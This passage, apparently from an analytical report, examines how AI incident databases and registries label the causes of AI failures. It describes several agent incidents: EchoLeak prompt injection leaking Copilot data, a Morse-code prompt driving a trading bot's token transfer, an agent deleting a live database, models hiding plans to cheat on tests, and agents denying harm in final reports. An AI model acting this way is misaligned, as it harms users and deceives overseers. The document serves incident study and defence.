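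The entity label can also depend on how far back the coder looks. MIT's definition of "human" includes choosing poor training data as well as malicious design and misuse, so a coder who knew about the Arkansas errors might blame the people who wrote the software. In the sofa case, a coder relying on the newspaper would probably choose "AI" for all three versions. A coder with access to the retailer's files could choose "human" for all three, since people designed the service, tuned the model and wrote the prompt, so the label wouldn't distinguish the versions even with perfect information.

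### Why almost every incident is "post-deployment"

Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on the AIID, 958 are labeled post-deployment, 22 pre-deployment, and eight "other". The timing label records when the risk occurs, and most of the harm reported in the news occurs while people are using a system. The roughly 2 percent labeled pre-deployment is therefore not the share of failures that originated in design or training.

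Suppose the chatbot's supplier tuned the model to be agreeable in March, and the chatbot made the sofa customer its false promise in September. The tuning that caused the promise happened before deployment, but "post-deployment" is a reasonable label because the promise and the financial loss came afterwards.

MIT's own categories contain similar cases. Its subdomain for unequal performance across groups covers systems that work worse for some people because of their design and biased training data, and those causes arise before release. If a hospital's diagnostic tool then misses more illnesses in one ethnic group, the incident can belong to this subdomain and still be labeled post-deployment.

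However, the definition is not entirely consistent. MIT gives vulnerabilities caused by coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, so the Arkansas case could be pre-deployment too. A researcher studying when causes arise would need a separate field for the date or stage at which the fault entered the system.

### The distribution of MIT's labels

The AIID's copy of the labels attributes 699 of the 988 incidents to AI and 281 to humans. It classifies 560 as unintentional and 416 as intentional. The MIT tracker covers more incidents and shows a higher intentional share. That share was 51 percent in an earlier version of its results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, and is about half in the initiative's latest figures. The tracker also estimates how the European Union's AI Act would classify each incident.

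| Share of incidents | Labels on the AIID | Earlier tracker results | Latest tracker results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 42% | 51% | About half |
| Pre-deployment | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| High risk under the EU AI Act | Not included | 35% | 26% |
| Unacceptable risk under the EU AI Act | Not included | 3% | 5% |

Malicious use is the largest domain in the tracker, and most of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The share of incidents classed as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans. Around half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. These trends describe what people report to the AIID, which, as Hoffmann warns, overrepresents events that attract attention.

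Some of the change may also come from the labelling. In the earlier tracker results, 426 incidents, or 35 percent, were labelled as malicious use, which implies a total of about 1,200. If the labels on the original 988 had stayed the same, about nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be intentional to raise the share from 42 to 51 percent. That seems too high, given that the tracker attributed 57 percent of 2025's incidents to malicious actors. The AI Incident Database's own copy has also changed. It once listed 31 pre-deployment incidents, nine more than it does now, although the number of labelled incidents has grown. Anyone studying trends should therefore use labels from a single run of the model.

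An "intentional" label also leaves much of the cause unexplained. If a fraudster clones a voice to steal money, the label records the fraudster's intention, but a developer would still need to know why the voice generator accepted a recording of someone who hadn't consented, and whether a check was missing or failed.

### How much of the database the labels cover

Sidhu and colleagues observe that no taxonomy covers the whole AIID, while MIT says its tracker has classified every incident. These statements are compatible because the AIID's own site shows only some of MIT's labels. MIT's labels cover 988 incidents there, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports 1,600 on its separate website, which is close to the whole database.

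Labels made by people cover far fewer incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues found that 214 of more than 750 incidents on the AIID had labels from CSET's second version. They also counted 188 with labels from Pittaras and McGregor's GMF scheme. CSET's first version covered the whole database in 2021, but the AIID soon added incidents without those labels. A language model can label new incidents as they arrive and relabel old ones when the categories change.

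Besides its three causal labels, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker lists possible causes for individual incidents, which the model infers from the same public reports. The tracker's published summaries give totals for intent and timing but not for possible causes.

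## Inferring technical causes from public reports

Pittaras and McGregor tried to infer possible causes by hand, using their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, some years before the MIT tracker began listing them. Of the taxonomies the AI Incident Database currently lists, only GMF has labels for technical faults.

### Goals, methods and failure causes

A *goal* label records what the system was for, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". A *method* label records how engineers built it, for example with a "Transformer", the type of neural network behind most current language models. A *failure cause* label gives a technical reason for the harm. For example, "Concept Drift" means that the world has changed since the model was trained, and "Distributional Bias" roughly means that the training data contained too many of some cases and too few of others.

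Pittaras and McGregor put the three sets in this order because outsiders know less at each stage. News reports nearly always reveal the goal and often contain clues about the method, but identifying the failure cause usually takes expert analysis. Each label has a name of one to three words and a description of up to 30 words. Coders keep labels broad enough to fit many incidents, using "Clustering", for example, instead of the name of a particular clustering algorithm. If no existing label is suitable, they create one.

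### The coding procedure

The inference runs in six steps:

1. Read the reports and label the system's goal.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal, along with the methods that coders assigned to them.
3. Gather what specialists know about systems of this kind.
4. Infer the likely methods from the reports, the earlier incidents and the specialist knowledge.
5. Retrieve earlier incidents again, this time by method as well.
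6. Infer the likely failure causes, using the failure labels on the retrieved incidents as a guide.

For every label, the coder marks the supporting passages in the reports, explains the choice in a comment, and adds a confidence modifier. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident and a "potential" failure as one that probably did.

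Under these definitions, a coder can't record a cause that is possible but unlikely. Suppose a coder reading about the sofa thinks that just one of three things caused the incident, and that the missing policy lookup, the supplier's tuning and the old Christmas offer are equally likely. Each has a one-in-three chance, so none is probable, and the coder must either leave the field empty or overstate the evidence. The modifier also applies to one label at a time, so a reader needs the written comment to tell whether two "potential" labels mean two faults or a coder who couldn't decide between them.

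### Incident 72, step by step

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the procedure on the mistranslated greeting. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with the greeting in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police held him for several hours.

The coder takes the goal, "Translation", directly from the reports and uses it to find two earlier translation incidents. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Specialists then contribute what they know about how translation models represent text and about languages with little training text. From this, the coder assigns two method labels and two failure causes.

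| Part of the record | What the reports state | What the coder supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Facebook's software translated the post automatically | The label "Translation" |
| Methods | Facebook had announced a switch to neural machine translation that August | "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" |
| Failure causes | Arabic has many dialects, and translation software often gets it wrong | "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias" |

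The "Neural Network" label has good support, although the announcement of a switch doesn't prove that the new system handled this post. The failure causes have much less support. The passage about dialects concerns Arabic in general, so to infer "Limited Training Data" from it, the coder has to assume that the man wrote in a dialect, that Facebook had little text in that dialect, and that more of it would have prevented the error. The coder is open about this in the incident's public record, the AI Incident Database's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest*. The comment begins with "Presumably" and suggests that the dialect is "not represented adequately in the training data". But it is in the comment field for the goal, under a heading for known goals, so anyone who searched only the failure fields would miss it.

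The record has 26 reports, but not all of them are independent accounts of the event. Several repeat a story from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, and one is about a different event, in which a Kansas police officer used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car. Possibly none of the 26 gives the cause, because Facebook doesn't seem to have disclosed it. One report, The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017), quotes an engineering manager at the company who apologised and said only that the translation systems "made an error".

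The same article contains clues to other explanations. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's transliteration of the greeting wasn't a real Arabic word, though it could look like the verb "to hurt". The software may have confused two similar-looking forms, which could happen even with plenty of training text. According to the article, Facebook also displayed a translation automatically when the system assigned it high confidence. If so, either that confidence was misplaced or engineers had set the confidence threshold too low, and Facebook could have reduced the danger by hiding doubtful translations. Finally, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Such a review would probably have prevented the incident, but GMF has no label for its absence because that is not a technical fault.

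CSET's coders classed the incident as a specification failure, and MIT's model put it under lack of capability or robustness. "Limited Training Data" is more useful than either because it suggests a fix, collecting more text in the dialect, but it is also more likely to be wrong. Facebook could have checked this cause by counting how often the dialect appeared in its training data, then retraining the system with more of it and translating the greeting again.

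### What coders marked as known

Pittaras and McGregor had coded 41 incidents, or 12.4 percent of the database, by the time of a workshop in February 2023. The coders were machine-learning and AI safety researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise. They assigned each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes.

Of the labels, 48.68 percent were "known" and 51.32 percent were "potential". These figures make the causes look more certain than they were because they include the goals, which the design assumes are nearly all "known". The averages imply about 300 labels, of which about 50 were goals. If the assumption holds, roughly three in five of the remaining labels were only "potential".

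The AIID's GMF page has more recent counts for the five most common labels in each field. In the table, "or fewer" means that a label is outside the top five, so its count is at most that of the fifth most common label.

| Failure label | Incidents marked "known" | Incidents marked "potential" |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | 24 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | 15 or fewer |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | 15 or fewer |
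| Distributional Bias | 39 | 25 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | 15 or fewer |
| Limited Dataset | 36 or fewer | 26 |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 36 or fewer | 20 |
| Underfitting | 36 or fewer | 15 |

Coders using this scheme seldom know why a system failed, yet they mark many causes as "known", probably largely because of how the labels are worded. If a chatbot invents a court case, a coder can be almost certain that it is prone to generating misinformation, but that label describes the behaviour without explaining it. "Generalization Failure" is a similarly safe label whenever a system that usually works fails on an unusual input. "Limited Dataset", which names something an engineer could change, is instead the most common "potential" label. A researcher who keeps only the "known" labels to be careful may therefore end up with many descriptions of behaviour and comparatively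 few causes.

### Coverage and the hours needed

The GMF page gives counts only for individual labels, so the newest published total of incidents with GMF labels is still the 2024 figure of 188, about a quarter of the database at the time. If nobody has coded more incidents since then, coverage has fallen back to its starting level, at 12.5 percent of the 1,505 records that Wang and colleagues counted in June 2026.

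Pittaras and McGregor reported that coding an incident took 20 to 30 minutes while they were still creating labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. In mid-November 2026, the newest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828, which is slightly higher than the actual number of incidents. Subtracting the 188 leaves 1,640 to code. These would take one coder 82 to 137 hours at 3 to 5 minutes each, or 547 to 820 hours at 20 to 30 minutes each.

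The lower range is probably too optimistic. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a May 2026 talk (McGregor, 2026), put the number of reports at 6,173, or roughly four per incident. A coder who spends 3 to 5 minutes on an incident has about a minute per report, including time to choose labels and write the reasons. Newer kinds of system would also need new labels. If each incident takes ten minutes, which is a guess, the backlog would take about 270 hours, or seven working weeks. A second, independent coder would double that. The database has been adding about 60 incident numbers a month since the end of July, so keeping up would take one coder around ten hours a month.

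A small non-profit might struggle to pay for that much expert time, but it isn't an impossible amount. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) give a second reason to look for an alternative when they call labelling goals by hand "time consuming and speculative". This is a frank assessment, given that McGregor co-designed GMF. More hours would solve the problem of time but not of speculation, because a coder who spent a whole week on Incident 72 still couldn't see Facebook's training data.

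Their alternative comes from Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the AIID. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of what the system was meant to do, as somebody might have written it before launch. It writes a similar statement for each of a company's own AI projects. Software then turns the statements into embeddings and finds the closest matches. A team planning a code-completion tool could find an incident in which a different tool of that kind produced unlicensed code. Kornilova and colleagues warn that the generated statements can misrepresent a system, and that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk. The method replaces the first two steps of the GMF procedure, but the team still has to work out why the similar product failed.

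GMF had earlier supported a comparable service, the AIID's Risk Checklists. According to Paeth and colleagues, users could search for past incidents by the goals, methods and failures of the systems involved, to illustrate the risks of a similar system. Someone building a translation app could look up "Translation" and find the case of the arrested worker. But such a search can find only coded incidents, so with 188 of 1,505 coded, it would miss seven in eight. By September 2026, Risk Checklists was no longer in the site's menu.

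### When the precedents are guesses

Retrieving similar incidents to infer a cause is sensible if investigators established the causes of those incidents. If four translation failures all came from scarce training data, it is reasonable to suspect that a fifth did too. But GMF annotators inferred the causes of most precedents from news reports.

Suppose the first coder to label a translation failure guesses "Limited Training Data". The second coder retrieves that incident, finds the guess plausible and repeats it, and later coders do the same. The coder of the sixth incident then sees the same cause in all five precedents, though only the first label was an independent judgement. The confidence modifier offers little protection, because Pittaras and McGregor include past incidents in the information that coders should use to choose it. A coder could therefore enter a cause as "known" because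 earlier coders had repeatedly labelled it "potential".

Incident 72 may be a mild example of this. Both retrieved incidents involved sexist or racist translations, for which "Distributional Bias" is an obvious label. A greeting mistaken for a threat is a less obvious case of bias, and a coder who had not just read the other two incidents might have chosen a different label.

The same loop affects the research that Pittaras and McGregor hope the labels will support, such as finding which failures go with which goals and methods. Coders use the goal and methods to choose the failure label, so some of the association comes from the coding itself. As a remedy, coders could write down a cause before they see any precedents, then record whether the precedents changed their minds. Another remedy would be to show coders only precedents whose cause came from an investigation or a company's own account,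 though few incidents would qualify.

### Labels that drift, overlap and age

Open tagging lets the vocabulary grow with the technology, but it makes counts hard to compare over time. If a coder creates a label while working on the hundredth incident, nobody has considered it for the first 99. A search for that label will then miss any early incidents with that fault unless someone recodes them. Label names can also change. The published example for Incident 72 uses "Limited Training Data", while the site's current list has "Limited Dataset", apparently for the same idea.

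Some labels also overlap. If Facebook had too little text in the man's dialect, a coder could justify "Limited Dataset", "Distributional Bias" and "Generalization Failure" for that shortage alone. The average of 3.78 failure causes may therefore partly reflect several labels for the same fault. It also includes separate faults, as in one combination that Pittaras and McGregor mention, where a biased model goes unrepaired because nobody can inspect its workings.

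Broad labels can also hide differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues compare Tesla accidents in which the car brakes unexpectedly on a motorway with ones in which it misreads a stop sign. A coder without further details might give both the same harm and the same technical cause, a mismatch between training and road conditions, although engineers would need to fix different things. The researchers add that an investigator with inside information could be far more specific, and might find, for example, that a company's instructions to its human raters had biased the feedback used in training.

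Method labels go out of date faster than the others. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". GMF avoids this because coders can add labels, but its most common methods still belong to an earlier period. "Visual Object Detection" is the most common, with 74 incidents, and the most common goal is "Autonomous Driving". Adding "Transformer" doesn't fully solve the problem, because so many current chatbots, translators and image generators use transformers that the second round of retrieval, which searches by method, would do little to narrow the results.

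Paeth and colleagues note that when the harm from an incident continues for years, developers may replace the model or add safeguards in the meantime. The coder then has to label several systems in one record, each perhaps with its own faults.

### Misuse without a malfunction

In January 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to get a Florida couple to pay a fake vet bill. The image generator presumably worked as its makers intended, producing a convincing picture on request, so the incident involved real harm but no technical failure to code.

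Such cases make up a large part of the AIID. Of the 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, 12 under synthetic sexual abuse and 12 under other misuse of synthetic media. These 76 are just over half of the total, though the groupings are editorial. A few of them do involve errors, such as a chatbot that wrongly called a genuine video a deepfake. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) covers 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and attributes most of them to problems in how people used the technology.

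Paeth and colleagues answer that coders needn't apply GMF to incidents without a technical failure. This is reasonable and would shrink the backlog, perhaps by half. But it leaves the failure field empty both for incidents that nobody has coded and for those with no technical failure. A "no technical failure" label would distinguish them. Without one, a researcher can't calculate what share of AI incidents involve a malfunction.

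It can also be hard to decide whether anything malfunctioned. McGregor suggests looking at the system's guardrails. If a model fulfils a request that its company meant it to refuse, he treats the misuse as a security incident, and a coder could then look for the fault in the safeguard. In May 2026, for instance, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. The user acted on purpose, but the bot should not have made the transfer. If a developer had never built a guardrail, there would be no breach under McGregor's test, although leaving it out was a design choice that somebody could reverse.

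Kornilova and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about unintended harm. In their view, a hiring model that has learned from biased decisions isn't malfunctioning when it reproduces the patterns in its data, and neither is a language model that invents a citation, since its training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. GMF coders would readily label the first "Distributional Bias" and the second "Misinformation Generation Hazard". Whether these cases count as failures depends on whether one judges the system by what its developers trained it to do or by what its users need. Users' needs seem the better standard for preventing harm, and GMF's labels fit that standard as long as readers don't take "failure" to mean that something broke.

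### Revising the guesses

Pittaras and McGregor defend their inferences by arguing that incomplete reports make uncertainty unavoidable and that it is better to record it than to hide it. They repeat this argument with Paeth and colleagues. Anyone can check a GMF label against the passages and comments behind it, and can filter out the "potential" labels. Editors and experts can later upgrade, downgrade or replace a label.

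Being able to revise labels is a good answer to the complaint that a particular label is speculative. If Facebook published an explanation of the mistranslation, an editor could attach it to Incident 72 and correct the failure causes, and readers could see what had changed. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the collection as a whole, because revision takes new evidence and someone with time to use it, and news coverage usually moves on before a cause emerges. For example, the comment on Incident 72 still included the word "Presumably" in 2026, nine years after the arrest.

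Correcting one label also doesn't correct later labels based on it. If an editor withdrew "Limited Training Data" from Incident 72, later incidents whose coders had used that label as a precedent would keep their own labels. The editor could find those incidents only if the coders had named the precedent in their comments.

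## Recording how AI agents fail

An AI agent works by sending emails, running commands or moving money, so outsiders can often find out what triggered it, what it did and whether a person approved it, whereas they see only the wrong sentence when a translation system makes a mistake. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry around such facts. It held 487 records in September 2026. For each fact, its curators must either enter a code or mark that the sources don't give it. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues had listed the evidence an investigator would need from a company to work out why its agent failed.

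### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Each record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0039. The project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, uses the slogan "CVE for agent incidents". Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, a security company, and Kumar and the four co-authors all work for Anaconda. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents and they decided what to collect and how to label it. Such a company gains if attacks look common, though one of the paper's main findings is that agents often fail without an attacker.

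The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court filings and the press, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The team excluded another 52 leads because nobody could retrieve a source that supported them. The public can submit further cases through Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* web form, and these also need a retrievable source that supports them.

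A record can describe one accident, a whole criminal campaign or a security flaw that nobody has exploited. A campaign gets one record however many victims it has. If criminals later exploit a recorded flaw, the attack gets its own record only if it has its own source and raises a separate question about harm.

The registry covers generative systems and autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, but only cases that involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority. It excludes deepfakes and non-generative systems that decide eligibility, so the Arkansas home-care algorithm would probably not qualify. The sofa chatbot could qualify if it looked up the returns policy, because that is retrieval, but it might not if it answered from general knowledge, unless the curator counts speaking for the retailer as delegated authority. The curator would therefore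 need to know part of the cause before deciding whether to admit the case.

### What each record contains

In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking anything in the message. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The table shows how the registry's main fields apply to it. Kumar and colleagues state the values for autonomy and harm, and the other values follow from their published definitions.

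| Field | Possible values | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent; a person acting on its output; nobody, because the AI was the target; nobody, because someone only drew out a response | The agent |
| How the event came to light | In the wild; safety failure; responsible disclosure; research demonstration | Responsible disclosure |
| Attack surface | One or more of 12 kinds of system, such as a coding agent or browser agent | Enterprise assistant |
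| Initial trigger | One of eight families, including attacks, misuse and action without an adversary | Instructions planted in content the agent read |
| Autonomy | Assistant; approval-gated; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous | Assistant |
| Safeguard | Eleven kinds, "none" or "unknown", and whether something bypassed it | Whatever the sources report |
| Realised harm | True or false | False |
| Evidence | A retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation | A sentence confirming the flaw |

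The realised harm field for EchoLeak is set to false because nobody documented harm to a customer, although a paper about it called it a "real-world" exploit. Coders judge autonomy by what the agent did in the event and ignore the product's advertised abilities. Copilot counts as an assistant because it fetched the email while answering a user's question. A coding agent counts as semi-autonomous if it runs consequential commands without separate approval, as Replit's did when it deleted a company's live database.

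If the sources don't mention a safeguard, coders enter "unknown" instead of "none". Otherwise a reader might conclude that most agents run without safeguards, when journalists hadn't asked about them. The sources give no safeguard outcome for 390 of the 487 records, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every one. Enkrypt AI tells security teams that the registry records what an agent "could touch" and whether a safeguard held. An engineer looking for a fault in a deployment configuration would want these fields most, but they are among those most often marked "unknown".

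The quotation lets readers check that a source made a claim, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it can't show the claim is true. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared their 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of the two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

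One curator made or settled all of the registry's first labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so the registry has no measure of agreement between independent reviewers. Wang, Alam and colleagues had two language models label their cases separately, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the field.

Even a record with every field filled in would not always identify a cause. The three versions of the sofa case would receive the same codes, because in each one a person relied on a chatbot's output, no adversary was involved and the harm was real. The registry also assigns each record one or more of ten risk categories from OWASP, a software security organisation. Some of these are more specific, such as misuse of a legitimate tool or abuse of an agent's credentials. But automatic rules alone assigned the categories for 175 of the 451 records within OWASP's scope.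 Kumar and colleagues recommend using the categories to find similar cases but advise against using them to estimate how common each mechanism is.

### How disclosure determines the share of harm

Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the 336 records in which a generative system acted as an agent. Of these, 81 (24 percent) involved realised harm. That percentage depends mostly on how the events became public.

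| How the event came to light | Harm in the full registry | Harm in the main population |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 92 of 110 | 44 of 56 |
| Safety failure: the agent failed without an adversary | 87 of 92 | 34 of 38 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a product | 2 of 199 | 2 of 164 |
| Research demonstration: researchers showed what could happen | 3 of 86 | 1 of 78 |
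| Total | 184 of 487 | 81 of 336 |

The class doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. An attack in the wild can fail, and a demonstration can hurt someone, as when researchers' code ran on the computers of 16 people who hadn't consented. Such exceptions are rare, with 28 in the full registry.

Of the 336 records in the main population, 24 percent involved realised harm, and 242 are researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. Another hundred harmless demonstrations would lower the share with realised harm to 19 percent without making any agent safer. One independent research website is the first source for 75 records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share to 31 percent, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading 24 percent as the risk of using an agent.

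Coders marked 113 records in the full registry as debatable on who acted. Depending on how one resolves them, harm could account for 27 to 42 percent of all records in which an agent acted.

### Does autonomy cause harm?

Records of more autonomous agents more often involve harm. Harm appears in 8 percent of records for assistants and for agents that need approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. These shares alone are not enough to conclude that autonomy is dangerous, because the records for each level come from different sources. In the table, "actual use" combines attacks in the wild with safety failures, and "research" combines disclosures with demonstrations.

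| Autonomy | Records | From actual use | Harm overall | Harm in actual use | Harm in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Across levels, the share of records involving harm follows the share from actual use almost exactly. Most records about assistants come from researchers looking for flaws, and hardly any of those involve a victim. Among records from actual use, harm is common at every level. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the harm shares for the full registry as if each level had the same mix of disclosure classes, they got 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, with no steady rise. They caution that the approval-gated figure is based on very few cases from actual use.

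None of this shows that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents do more damage in use, more of their records will come from actual use, and equalising the mix of classes will hide part of that effect. A fair comparison also needs data on exposure, or how much each kind of agent was used, which the registry doesn't have. The main population has 32 harmful records for fully autonomous agents and two for approval-gated ones. If companies gave fully autonomous agents 16 times as many tasks as approval-gated ones, both would have the same number of harmful records per task.

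An experiment can avoid the problem by giving the same agents similar work with and without an approval step. Wang, Alam and colleagues did roughly this when they rebuilt reported incidents as simulations. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions. For some of the incidents, the researchers added a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for, and no model caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. This is better evidence that approval steps prevent harm than the registry's percentages are, although the sessions with and without approval did not cover the same set of incidents. The drawback was that one model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed only 7 of its 27 tasks with approval, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard.

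### Failures without an attacker

Kumar and colleagues suggest using the registry to find what safety tests leave out. As an example, they examined InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases that combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in material that the agent reads. The researchers matched the tools to the registry's 12 kinds of system and found that the suite covers three: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). The count depends on this matching because InjecAgent runs every test in the same generic software.

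None of InjecAgent's cases covers failures without an adversary. The registry has 92 of these, such as agents that deleted files or published material nobody had asked them to publish. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so this isn't a defect in the suite. But a company that relied on it alone wouldn't learn whether its agent might delete the wrong folder in ordinary use. To test for that, Kumar and colleagues propose varying the agent's workload, its permissions and the state of its surroundings, without adding an attacker.

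The two collections give different figures for how much real harm happens without an attacker. In the registry's main population, 34 of the 81 harmful records (42 percent) are safety failures. Wang, Alam and colleagues count 62 of 72 (86 percent). The difference probably comes largely from what each team included. The registry's "in the wild" class covers misuse and criminal campaigns, while Wang, Alam and colleagues left out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counted threat reports separately. By either count, tests limited to attacks miss a large part of the problem.

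In 36 records of the full registry, a person caused the consequence by acting on the AI's output, and harm occurred in 31 of them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify such breakdowns between agents and people in more detail.

### The evidence an investigator needs

Aviation investigators use a classification system that traces an accident from a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Ezell and colleagues adapted this approach to AI agents, using three groups of factors.

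*System factors* stay the same each time someone uses the agent. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and connects it to its tools. A scanner that fails to catch malicious instructions is a fault in the scaffolding. The three possible causes of the sofa promise fit these subcategories fairly well. The missing policy lookup belongs to the scaffolding, the supplier's tuning to feedback data, and the Christmas offer to the system prompt.

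*Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use. For example, a support agent may normally check a customer's order history before giving advice. If it reaches a limit on lookups, it may give generic advice instead.

*Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to add payments to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code, or fail to understand that subscribers need regular billing. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or write the right feature without handling errors. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe visible behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind.

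They then match each kind of evidence to the factors it can help establish.

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documents, record of changes | Yes | No | No |
| User's request, outside information, details of the tools and their state | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning traces, responses, actions and timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
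| Exact version and settings, access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Investigators would use the evidence in the last row mainly to rerun the incident. For the sofa case, they could start with the retailer's system prompt, which would contain the Christmas offer if the prompt was at fault. They could then check the scaffolding logs to see whether the chatbot looked up the policy. If they found no problem in either place, they would have to ask the model's supplier what feedback it used in training and what it had recently changed. The evidence belongs to two companies, and either could refuse to share it.

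Ezell and colleagues recommend publishing only some of this information. An incident report would give the exact model version, basic information about the tools, and logs with private details removed. Developers would keep complete logs and internal documents for investigators who ask, but the logs may be deleted before anyone does. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and under agreements with some customers it kept none. If the sofa customer waited six weeks before going to the newspaper, the conversation might already be gone.

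Thirty days may be much too short for agents under attack, because an attacker can tamper with an agent's stored memory long before anyone sees an effect. For such cases, *Beyond Predictable Paths* extends the list to include records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it passed to other agents, and what messages the agents exchanged.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

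A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working through a task. Of the evidence listed, it is the easiest to treat as an explanation, because it can look like one. OpenAI's models, for instance, wrote in their traces about cheating on a test before they did it. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace doesn't always reflect what led to the action. Developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating can also teach it to hide the plan and still cheat.

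Wang, Alam and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 164 experimental sessions in which two other models had caused harm. The agent did not name the danger before acting in any of them. An agent's account after the event is not dependable either. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final messages in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Investigators therefore need the record of what the agent did and what its tools returned.

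Those records can also help locate the fault. In 64 of the 164 sessions, the agent had read something that showed the danger before it acted, so the failure would be one of observation or understanding under Ezell and colleagues' categories. In the other 100, nothing the agent had read showed the danger. Blaming the model's understanding in those cases would overlook the simpler remedy of giving the agent the missing information.

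### Coding what is public or obtaining what isn't

The Copilot email shows how the two approaches differ. The registry records that the agent acted, that planted text triggered it and that researchers found the flaw before anyone documented harm. Ezell and colleagues, also using public information, concluded that Copilot's scaffolding had neither filtered out the malicious instructions nor stopped the private data from leaving. They couldn't tell whether the model mistook the attacker's text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would need Microsoft's logs, the model's reasoning traces and documents describing its defences before and after the repair.

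*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one invented incident through three levels of access. The conclusions an investigator can support depend on whether they see only inputs and outputs, also have deployment logs, or can also inspect the model and its training data.

The registry has hundreds of comparable records, but many lack the facts needed to identify a cause. Ezell and colleagues ask for those facts, but their one full case study lacked them, so nobody yet knows how well investigators would use the framework with complete evidence.

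METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, catalogues agents' behaviour in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach, or how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. These scores help readers judge how worrying a case is, but not what caused the behaviour. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, with permission to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

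### Testing a reported cause from outside

Wang, Alam and colleagues offer a way to test causes without a company's logs. They treat the cause named in a report as a claim and build two simulations of the incident, identical except that one lacks the suspected hazard. They then run agents in both:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with it − harm rate without it

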